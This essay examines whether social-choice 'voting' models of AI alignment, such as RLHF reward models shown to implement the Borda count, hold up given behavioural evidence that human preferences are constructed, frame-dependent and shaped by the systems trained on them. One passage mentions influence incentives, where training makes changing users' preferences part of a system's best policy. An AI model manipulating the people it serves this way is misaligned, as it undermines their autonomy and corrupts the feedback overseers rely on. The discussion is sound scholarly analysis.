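# Constructed and changing preferences as an objection to voting models of AI alignment

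## What voting models of alignment assume about preferences

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and prefer. People disagree about how these systems should behave, so anyone working on alignment has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. A voting model of alignment is any view that developers should set an AI system's behaviour by aggregating people's preferences under a rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* for taking such rules from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

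Critics of voting models object that people often have no settled preferences to count. People form many of their preferences while answering the question, change them after some thought, and pick some up from the systems that learn from their answers. How serious this objection is depends on what a voting model assumes about preferences, and the simplest way to find out is to follow the preferences through the training process.

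### From comparisons to a trained model

That process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an output good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no formula for which poem is better, but a reader can still pick one. In three steps, RLHF uses picks like this to further train a language model that can already answer questions.

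First, developers collect comparisons. A rater (a person whose judgments of AI outputs are used in training or evaluation) sees a prompt with two possible outputs and says which is better. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often keep only which output the rater preferred.

Next, they fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its last stage altered so that it produces a single number, a score, for any output to any prompt. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 when their scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$:

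$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose three raters in four prefer output X to output Y. The formula matches that rate when X's score is about 1.1 higher than Y's. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 11.1 and 10. Fitting minimizes the average penalty across comparisons, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.1, the penalty is 0.29 for each rater who picked X and 1.39 for each who picked Y, an average of 0.56. The average penalty would be 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.80 with a gap of 3, because the penalty for the one rater in four who picked Y grows much larger. The fit therefore settles at 1.1, which puts X ahead, but by less than if every rater had picked it.

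In the last step, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including training against automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics, where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly governs style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

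### Profiles and rules

Social choice theory starts from a profile, which is the list of every person's preferences. A social choice function takes a profile and returns one or more winners. A social welfare function takes a profile and returns a consistent ranking of all the options. A reward model resembles a social welfare function because its scores rank every output. The trained system is closer to a social choice function because it mostly produces whatever scored highest.

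Conitzer and colleagues give a preference profile of 23 voters that shows how much the result depends on the voting rule. The voters can stand for raters, and the options for three possible answers to one prompt.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each of the three answers wins under a different voting rule. The Borda count gives an answer two points for every first place and one for every second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six ballots to their second choices; A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers head to head, and here the results form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest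 victory, A's over B, so B wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, the only voting rule that meets a short list of modest-looking conditions is a dictatorship. The rule must produce a consistent ranking for every possible profile of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only how individuals rank those two. Much of social choice theory since then has debated which condition to relax, and that debate takes the profile as given.

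### Why ordinary training counts as voting

None of the three steps of RLHF involves explicitly choosing a voting rule. Developers usually describe fitting a reward model as statistical estimation, in which each rater perceives a shared standard of quality with some error, and enough comparisons average the error out. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies social choice theory to alignment, that this description fails when raters really disagree. Fitting a single score then means combining conflicting preferences by some rule, and one can ask which rule that is.

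Under ideal conditions the rule is the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, though Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking tournament players in 1929. In this setting an output's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit the scores satisfy

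$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right]$$

where $z$ is the randomly drawn alternative. In words, the win rate that the reward model predicts for each output, averaged over its rivals, equals the output's actual average win rate. (If the two differed, moving that output's score a little would lower the total penalty, so the fit would not yet be the best one.) And the higher an output's score, the higher its predicted average win rate. Ranking outputs by score is therefore the same as ranking them by Borda score.

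If all 23 raters judge all three pairs, the best-fitting scores are about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C, which matches the Borda order. The fitted model gets two of the three majorities wrong. It predicts that 51% of raters prefer C to B, but 57% prefer B to C. It also predicts a majority for B over A, but the actual majority favours A by one rater. Any fit to this profile must get at least one majority wrong, because scores always put the options in a single order and so cannot reproduce a circle of majorities.

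The last step of training can then turn a slight lead in score into a large difference in probability. Suppose the system starts out equally likely to give B and C. The survey's idealised formula for the trained system multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. At $\beta = 50$, the system becomes about eighteen times as likely to give C as B because C scored one Borda point more.

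The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. A real reward model is trained on a sparse sample and scores all outputs with the same set of parameters, so it only approximates the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in a simple class of such models, the fit can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts head-to-head victories and would leave the three answers above in a tie. Despite these qualifications, training still applies some rule to the raters' input.

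### The fixed-input assumption

The Borda theorem relies on few assumptions about the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that for any two outputs there is a fixed probability that the first beats the second, and that the order of presentation makes no difference. They group everything else that might affect a judgment, including who the rater is and plain error, under "hidden context". The theorem holds whatever that context contains, even if raters choose at random with those fixed probabilities.

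Calling the result a collective decision of the raters also requires that their preference profile exist before anyone elicits it, not depend on how it is elicited, and not change because of the decision made from it. The three parts of this fixed-input assumption (existence, invariance and independence) can fail separately. A rater may have a firm ranking that a badly worded question distorts, so that existence holds but invariance fails. Independence fails if a rater answers every version of a question the same way, but a year of talking to the system trained on those answers changes what they want.

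Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), a founding work of social choice theory, explicitly assumes that each individual has "a definite ordering of all conceivable social states". This means that each person has compared every possible pair of states before learning which options are available. The assumption requires only that this ordering exist. The ordering can rest on any standards the person cares about, including equality, so it need not reflect selfish or trivial wants. Lambert similarly writes that the intellectual history of RLHF rests on the premise that human preferences exist in some form.

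The claim that preferences are constructed challenges the assumption of existence, that each person has a ranking for the voting model to use. On this claim, people assemble their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations the question makes salient. Evidence of non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion on the matter, challenges the same assumption, as does evidence that raters contradict their own earlier judgments. Reflection raises another problem for it. If someone's ranking changes after better information and more thought, that person has at least two rankings that could go in the profile, and the voting model needs one.

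Invariance means that equivalent questions yield the same profile. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express preferences, and RLHF relies on its different forms agreeing. Arrow shows that if a person's choices come from a consistent ordering, their choices from every pair determine their choice from any larger set, so side-by-side comparisons could be enough. Developers sometimes derive comparisons from grades instead. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-graded output for a prompt with a lower-graded one. This is sound only if grading and comparing put the outputs in the same order.

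The classic evidence against invariance is preference reversal, in which people choose one option over another but name a higher price for the one they rejected. Framing effects are also evidence against it. A frame is a feature of the question, such as its wording or response scale, that respondents would agree should not matter. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge in passing that the choice of feedback format may lead to differently aligned systems and affect how people behave when giving feedback.

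Arrow stated the independence assumption explicitly in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he assumed that "individual values are taken as data" and that the way a group decides cannot change them. He called this the standard view in economic theory, but noted that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had all called it unrealistic. His wording is broader than independence alone, since it covers the process of deciding as well as the resulting decision.

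Arrow also justifies the stipulation by arguing that if the method of choice can alter people's values, it becomes much harder to say what it means for one method to be better than another. In the example of the 23 raters, one can compare the Borda count with instant runoff because both rules use the same rankings. If using the Borda count led some raters to rank the answers differently, there would be two sets of rankings, and each rule might look better when judged by the set it had helped to produce.

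Work on RLHF has mostly kept the assumption that preferences are fixed. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) list differences between the two settings. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates and voters who rank them all, whereas RLHF has an endless supply of possible outputs and raters who each see a few. They identify fixed preferences as a common assumption of social choice theory and build the same assumption into their own model of raters.

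Lambert notes that chatbot companies now collect comparisons and thumbs-up ratings from everyday users, so a system trained on one round of feedback can talk to the people who provide the next. The main objection to assuming independence concerns influence incentives, which are features of a training objective that make changing people's preferences part of the best policy. Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to a restricted set of options, also count against independence when an earlier collective decision restricted those options. Dynamic social choice does not assume independence and looks for rules that can handle a preference profile that changes over time, possibly because of the group's own past decisions.

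## The case that there are no fixed preferences to count

The main evidence against the existence and invariance parts of the fixed-input assumption comes from behavioural decision research, a branch of psychology that studies how people actually choose. This evidence is decades older than chatbots, and much of it began with studies of gambling.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

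Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

Earlier work had suggested to the two psychologists that people look mostly at probabilities when they choose between bets, and mostly at payoffs when they put a price on one. If so, many people should choose the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot. Standard economic theory rules this out because it assumes that both answers come from the same underlying values.

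In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. The stakes were imaginary. Across six pairs, the answers fell out like this:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

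The students chose the safe bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, pricing the long shot higher. They weren't indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale, they rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong when they went on to reverse it (3.10) as when they stuck to it (3.06).

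Perhaps people have a fixed preference and sometimes slip when reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple model. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and misreports that preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the top row of the table $a$ and $b$, and the bottom row $c$ and $d$. Whatever the two error rates are, the model then implies

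$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}$$

The left side can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. The right side comes to about 0.29, so no combination of error rates fits the table exactly. The model comes closest at $p = 0.5$, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

A later experiment gave 14 students strong reasons to answer carefully. They played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel and made each choice and named each price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. A randomly drawn counteroffer determined whether they sold each bet, so they did best by naming their true price. In their final answers, six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so some of the time.

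One interviewed student consistently ranked two bets in one order when choosing between them and in the opposite order when pricing them. According to the notes to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, the student chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times, but priced the first bet at 400 each time and the second at 500, 650 and finally 550.

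The experimenters warned students who reversed that a trader could exploit them. At this student's final prices, the trader sells the student the long shot for 550 points, takes it back in exchange for the safe bet (which the student prefers), and then buys back the safe bet for 400. The student has lost 150 points and holds no bet, and the trader can start again. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused to change anything and insisted their answers reflected how they felt.

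### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other, as Slovic (1995) reports in *The Construction of Preference*, a review of the first decades of this research.

Economists were not convinced. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen reasons why the reversals might not matter to economics, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They ran their own experiments, which they said were meant to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They added special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of tasks and tested whether people were bargaining when they named a price, but the reversals persisted. Other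 economists still found reversals when they raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of the participant.

Two later teams eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These results give a voting model only limited support, because ordinary AI feedback lacks the pressure that removed the reversals. Raters don't lose money when their grades contradict their choices. It is also unclear whether trading in a market reveals a preference people already had or trains them into one.

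Slovic describes a 1990 experiment with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which 90% of reversals violated invariance, or "procedure invariance" as psychologists call it. In the other 10%, people's choices ran in a circle. If circles had explained the reversals, the questions themselves could have been sound, which is another way to try to rescue the idea of a single preference order. The experiment separated the two explanations by adding a sure sum of cash. Suppose the student who priced the long shot at 550 and the safe bet at 400 is offered 475 points. If the student prefers the long shot to 475 points, and 475 points to the safe bet, their choices form a circle, since they also prefer the safe bet to the long shot. If they take the 475 points over the long shot, which they priced at 550, their prices and choices disagree. Most often, people had priced the long shot above what their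 choices implied. Slovic adds that calling this "overpricing" does not mean that the choice is the true preference and the price is a mistake.

### Saving 200 people or letting 400 die

Changing how the options are described can have the same effect as changing the task. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to pick one of two programs against it. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of them, 72% picked A.

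A second group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there would be a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% picked the certain outcome. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same shift among university faculty and physicians.

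This framing effect is a serious problem for a vote because it reverses the result. A large majority of the first group supports the certain outcome, while a large majority of the second supports the gamble.

### How people put an answer together

Slovic uses a baseball joke from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler to separate three views of preferences. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that people have preferences and report them with some error. Another calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences directly. A third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view, that for many questions people construct the preference while answering.

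How they do so is less settled. In 1988 Tversky, Samuel Sattath and Slovic proposed one explanation, contingent weighting, in which the weight people give each attribute of an option depends on the task. When people choose between options, they give the most weight to whichever attribute seems most important, partly because that makes the choice easy to justify. They weigh the attributes more evenly when they have to produce a number.

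They tested this with two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose between them, 67% of respondents chose the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally good. For example, the program that saved more lives cost $55 million. If that figure was missing and someone filled in $40 million, they thought the program was worth less than it cost, and so should choose the cheaper one. Only 4% of the preferences inferred this way favoured the program that saved more lives.

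Here is how the same thing could happen to a rater comparing two chatbot answers. Say that answer A deserves 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and answer B deserves 6 and 8. Let $w$ be the weight on accuracy, so that an answer's overall value is

$$V = w \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{warmth}$$

If the rater chooses side by side with $w = 0.7$, A wins by 6.8 to 6.6. If the rater grades each answer separately with $w = 0.5$, B wins by 7 to 6, even though the rater's view of each answer's accuracy and warmth hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but the direction matches what Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. Choosing favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more than rating did, and rating favoured it more than filling in missing values did.

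A related effect helps explain why preferences between bets reverse. People give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as the answer, so dollar prizes count for more when the answer is a dollar price. When Slovic and colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data that did not fit this account, and proposed that people switch to a different rule for combining probabilities and payoffs when the task changes. On either account, the task affects how people rank the bets.

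Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed query theory, a memory-based account of how people judge value, to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. They propose that people judge value by asking themselves a series of questions, one at a time, such as "why would I want this?" and "why wouldn't I?". People recall more and richer reasons for the first question, partly because those reasons interfere with recalling later ones. Sellers start with reasons to keep the object and buyers with reasons to keep their money. When the experimenters told people to reverse the order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or vanished. If this carries over to AI feedback, asking which of two answers is more harmful should bring their faults to mind first, and asking which is more helpful should bring up their merits.

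The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinion surveys, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RLHF. In Zaller's account, people hold many considerations on a political topic, some on each side, rather than a single "true" attitude. When asked a question, they sample from whichever considerations are salient and answer on that basis. For example, a rater might have ten considerations, six for answer A and four for answer B, and go with the majority of three recalled at random. This rater picks A two times in three. If the wording of the question guarantees that one of the three is a particular point for B, the rater picks A only when both of the others favour A, which happens 42% of the time. The wording changes the rater's more likely answer from A to B, even though the rater's considerations are the same.

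### People with no opinion at all

Zaller's respondents have too many considerations to give one stable answer. Philip Converse, another political scientist, had concluded in 1964 that many survey respondents had no attitude to report. When surveys asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the answers on several issues were so weakly related that many respondents seemed to be answering at random. People give such answers, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

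Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF needs to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, because the two carry different amounts of information. A rater who gives wildly different scores to a chatbot's routine greeting probably has no view of it, so the scores are not evidence of what the rater values. A rater who wavers over a neutral reply to a political question may be weighing real considerations that conflict. If that rater chooses the neutral reply in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a weak preference and train on it. They admit that the two categories overlap and report inconsistent answers in two AI feedback datasets.

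The distinction also matters for aggregation. If people with no opinion answer at random, their answers shrink the margin of a vote but favour neither side, and adding more raters makes the result more reliable. Constructed preferences, however, can all shift in the same direction. In the first betting experiment, nearly all the reversals went from the safe bet to the long shot, and testing a thousand more students would only have given a more precise measure of that shift. The usual description of reward modelling, in which enough comparisons average out the raters' errors, doesn't account for errors that raters share.

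### The argument against voting models

Put together, the evidence supports an argument with four premises.

1. An aggregation rule maps profiles to outcomes.
2. Profiles come from elicitation procedures.
3. Equivalent procedures can yield different profiles from the same people, and the differences can be large enough to change the outcome.
4. No procedure is privileged, in the sense of yielding the profile that records what people really prefer.
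5. Therefore the outcome depends on the procedure as well as on the people, and there is no correct profile against which to check it.

An example with five raters shows the problem. Each rater judges answers A and B twice, once by comparing them side by side and once by scoring each on a ten-point scale when it is shown separately.

| Raters | Side by side | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|---|
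| 1–3 | A | 6 | 7 |
| 4–5 | B | 5 | 8 |

When the five raters choose between the answers side by side, A wins by three votes to two. If each rater's vote instead goes to the answer they graded higher, B wins by five votes to none, with the same raters and the same majority rule. Raters 1 to 3 could all be like the rater above, who gave accuracy more weight when choosing than when grading.

A different voting rule wouldn't help, because with only two options the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all agree with the majority. Each of them picks A from one profile and B from the other. In the example of the 23 raters, the same profile produced different winners under different rules, but here the winner depends only on how someone asked the question. The reward model's ranking also changes with the question. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the side-by-side choices put A ahead by about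 0.41, while scores fitted to comparisons derived from the grades put B ahead. Because the raters are unanimous in those comparisons, the fit keeps improving as B's lead grows, until something else in the training stops it.

Defenders of voting models can accept the first three premises, at least for some questions. The dispute is over the fourth, which the objection needs. If side-by-side choice recorded what people really prefer and grading distorted it, then the five raters would prefer A. This would be a measurement problem, which developers could in principle fix by no longer using grades.

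The case for the fourth premise is that nothing outside people's answers seems able to settle which answer is right. Slovic compares eliciting preferences to weighing objects. A pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order of weight, and if they disagreed, one could find out which was faulty. When choosing and pricing disagree, no further measurement can show which is right. Consistency requires the student with the two bets to change an answer, but doesn't determine which one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". If so, a better procedure would have no untouched preference to find.

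Some ways of asking do seem better than others, however. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints on a landscape. Which of two mountains looks taller may depend on where one stands, but one of them is taller. They also give an example in which people seem to recognise the better view. When respondents faced two separate money decisions, 73% picked a combination that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. They could have had a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another group saw the two combinations already added up, everyone took the better deal. It is hard to believe that the separate questions reveal people's preferences as well as the combined one does. Ghafouri and colleagues also think some preferences are genuine, and propose to identify them by their stability over time and across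 equivalent wordings.

But the disease problem has no better deal to find, because its two descriptions cover the same outcomes. The five raters' answers don't contain one either. A defender who rejects the fourth premise has to explain what makes one procedure right in such cases, and whether any frame is neutral is disputed.

### Where preferences are steadier

None of this shows that people construct every preference from scratch. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies. In one of Slovic's examples, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference in this way. People are used to seeing prices on computers, but few have had to price clean air. Someone who has drunk both tea and coffee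 for years can presumably say which they like better, however you ask.

The same limit applies to AI feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and they say the problem arises in judgments of qualities like harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support. A rater who knows that an answer gets a date wrong will probably mark it down under any format. But the same rater's view of which of two replies to a grieving user is more appropriate may well depend on whether the replies appear together or one at a time.

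## The case that unstable answers still measure real preferences

A defender of voting models can accept that people answer the same question differently on different occasions, and still hold that the answers measure something. Economists have a standard account of what that is, called the random utility model. It gives each rater a stable value for each output, $v_A$ and $v_B$, and adds random disturbances, $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, that change from one occasion to the next. The rater picks A whenever

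$$v_A + \varepsilon_A > v_B + \varepsilon_B$$

The disturbances rarely change the answer when the stable values are far apart, but often do when the values are close. How often a rater picks A is therefore evidence of how strongly the rater prefers it. The Bradley–Terry formula is the special case in which the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), as Halpern and colleagues note.

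Constructed preferences fit this model surprisingly well. The rater described earlier had six considerations for A and four for B, and picked A two times in three. A defender can say that the rater's answers measure the balance of considerations, which stays at six to four whichever ones come to mind.

When answers from different people are pooled, wavering and disagreement look the same. Suppose half of all answers favour A. Every rater might be indifferent, or half might firmly want A and half firmly want B. If each rater answers once, nobody can tell these populations apart. If each answers twice, the indifferent raters contradict themselves half the time and the firm ones never do. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how common each kind of preference is. They add that the time a rater takes to answer can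 be evidence of how strong a preference is.

Without such extra information, the overall win rate is a poor measure of how strongly raters prefer one option. If every rater values A 0.4 more than B, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose A 60% of the time. It predicts the same rate if 65% of raters value A 2.5 more than B and the other 35% value B 8 more than A, though in that case raters on average value B about 1.2 more than A.

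### What averaging can and cannot do

Counting how many people prefer each answer is a more modest aim, and averaging serves it well when errors are even. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and every rater gives the wrong answer with probability 0.2. The share of answers that favour A is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

More generally, if a share $p$ of raters prefers A and each rater errs with probability $e$, the share of answers for A is $\frac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)(p - \frac{1}{2})$. As long as $e$ is below one half, errors shrink the majority's lead but can't reverse it. The developer can be equally confident of the result by paying for nearly three times as many answers.

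Now suppose that A is blunt and B is flattering, and that A's supporters often pick B in a weak moment. They err with probability 0.25, and B's supporters with probability 0.05. The share of answers for A becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.47$$

Collecting more data now makes the wrong result more likely. The table gives the probability that most answers favour A, the option that most raters prefer.

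| Number of answers | Everyone errs 20% of the time | A's supporters err 25% of the time, B's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 89% | 27% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 10,001 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

The raters in the last column are the more accurate group, since only 17% of their answers are wrong. Their majority vote still fails because their errors mostly go in the same direction. A developer therefore can't tell from raters' overall reliability whether averaging will work.

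The natural response is a better model of the errors. If $q$ is the share of answers for A, and $a$ and $b$ are the error rates of A's and B's supporters, a developer who knows all three can recover the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - b}{1 - a - b} = \frac{0.47 - 0.05}{1 - 0.25 - 0.05} = 0.6$$

Asking raters again can help when the error rates are unknown. If each rater answers three times, errs independently each time, and casts one vote for the answer they picked more often, A wins with 51% of the vote.

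Models can also include terms for particular raters and items, and can correct well for some biases. Suppose a rater picks A 70% of the time when it appears first and 50% of the time when it appears second. A model with a term for appearing first can estimate that effect and subtract it, which implies that the rater would pick A about 60% of the time if order had no effect.

Framing effects are harder to correct for, because they may not be independent from one answer to the next. If the wording leads the same quarter of A's supporters to pick B every time, the developer can't tell them apart from people who prefer B, however often the question is repeated. A model could include a term for the format, as it did for position. But it can reasonably put the unbiased answer midway between the two positions only because they are mirror images, which choosing and grading are not. For the five raters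 who favoured A by three to two side by side and B by five to none in their grades, a format term would record the difference without showing which format, if either, was unbiased.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models are available but object to treating unstable answers as if they differed only in how noisy they are, because this would erase their distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences. They also report that inconsistency in one set of harm ratings skews towards leniency, which standard noise models handle badly.

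### Counting only what survives a change of frame

Another defence relies on preferences that hold however the question is asked, instead of trying to find an unbiased question. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed it in *Beyond Revealed Preference* for welfare economics, which studies whether changes make people better off. They describe a choice situation by the available options and its "ancillary conditions", which are features that may affect the choice but that the person evaluating the choice treats as irrelevant, such as a default option or a number the chooser has just seen. Frames are ancillary conditions.

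Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating these conditions from the options by imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The order in which the buyer saw the cars is relevant only when the buyer does the choosing, so it is ancillary.

They then define an unambiguous choice relation, written $P^*$:

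$$x \, P^* \, y \quad \text{if the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

One answer is unambiguously chosen over another only if the other is never chosen from any set of options containing both, under any ancillary condition. The rater who favoured the more accurate answer A when choosing and the warmer answer B when grading didn't unambiguously choose either over the other. But an answer as accurate as A and as warm as B would beat each of them in both formats, so the rater's instability still allows some comparisons.

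The relation can't be circular. Suppose it ranked A over B, B over C, and C over A, and someone was offered all three. They couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But people always choose something, even if it is an option to take nothing, so such a circle is impossible. Someone who traded only according to this relation could not be caught in a money pump, as the student with the two bets was.

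The drawback is that the relation is incomplete. It doesn't rank two options if a change of frame reverses the choice between them. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity, and they prove that any other relation that never overrules a person's choice ranks fewer pairs. They also don't need the choices to reveal an underlying preference, because they think choices deserve respect simply as choices. Their proposal doesn't require any procedure to be privileged, so it answers the argument against voting models more directly than random utility does.

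Conitzer and colleagues point out that voters sometimes leave such gaps by ranking only a few of the options, and they include partial rankings among the forms that feedback to AI systems could take. The result of a majority rule then depends on how it treats the missing comparisons. If the higher grade counts as a choice in the example of the five raters, raters 4 and 5 favour B in both formats, while raters 1 to 3 switch and so leave the pair unranked. B wins by two to none if the rule counts only those who rank the pair, but there is no winner if it requires a majority of all five. Bernheim and Rangel's own extension to groups is more cautious still. It rules out an option only if everyone unambiguously chooses some other option over it, so here it rules out neither answer.

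Leaving out the raters who switch doesn't remove the influence of the question either, because the winner still depends on which set of frames the developer uses. With two answers and two frames, each rater who switches gives one vote to each side, so dropping them produces the same winner as pooling all the answers from both frames. Here the pool has three votes for A and seven for B, so B wins. If the developer had replaced the grades with a second side-by-side question, and everyone had answered it the same way as the first, A would have won by three to two.

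Testing preferences across more frames gives stronger evidence that those that hold up are stable, but fewer hold up. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if every conceivable choice situation counts, people's choices might be too inconsistent to be much use as a guide. They therefore allow evaluators to exclude situations in which people misunderstood what was on offer. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing a spoken description and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, the person probably couldn't read the written part, so the first choice is the better guide. Similarly, a developer could discard a comparison if a short test showed that the rater had missed a crucial sentence.

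They are more doubtful about following whatever a person chooses most often. One can create endless variations of a frame, so there is no obvious way to count them, and people may think best in an unusual situation. The random utility defence faces the same difficulty, because "the rater picks A in 75% of contexts" is a fact about the rater only once someone has decided which contexts to include.

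Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as anomalies shrink, so ignoring small inconsistencies gives approximately the right answer. This supports ordinary vote counting when one output is clearly better, but it gives no such assurance for contested judgments where framing changes many answers.

### The inner rational agent

Excluding mistakes requires some way to tell a mistake from a preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that many behavioural economists rely on an unsupported assumption to do this. They criticise "preference purification", the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have preferred without those errors. They say this approach pictures a human being as an inner rational agent with coherent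 preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent reasons its way to those preferences.

One of the proposals they criticise closely resembles a reward model with a correction for bias. A physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker would fit a model that includes the patient's biases, such as an extra weight on losses, then set the bias terms to neutral values and use the corrected model to guide the choice. The neutral values come from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which the patient may never have accepted.

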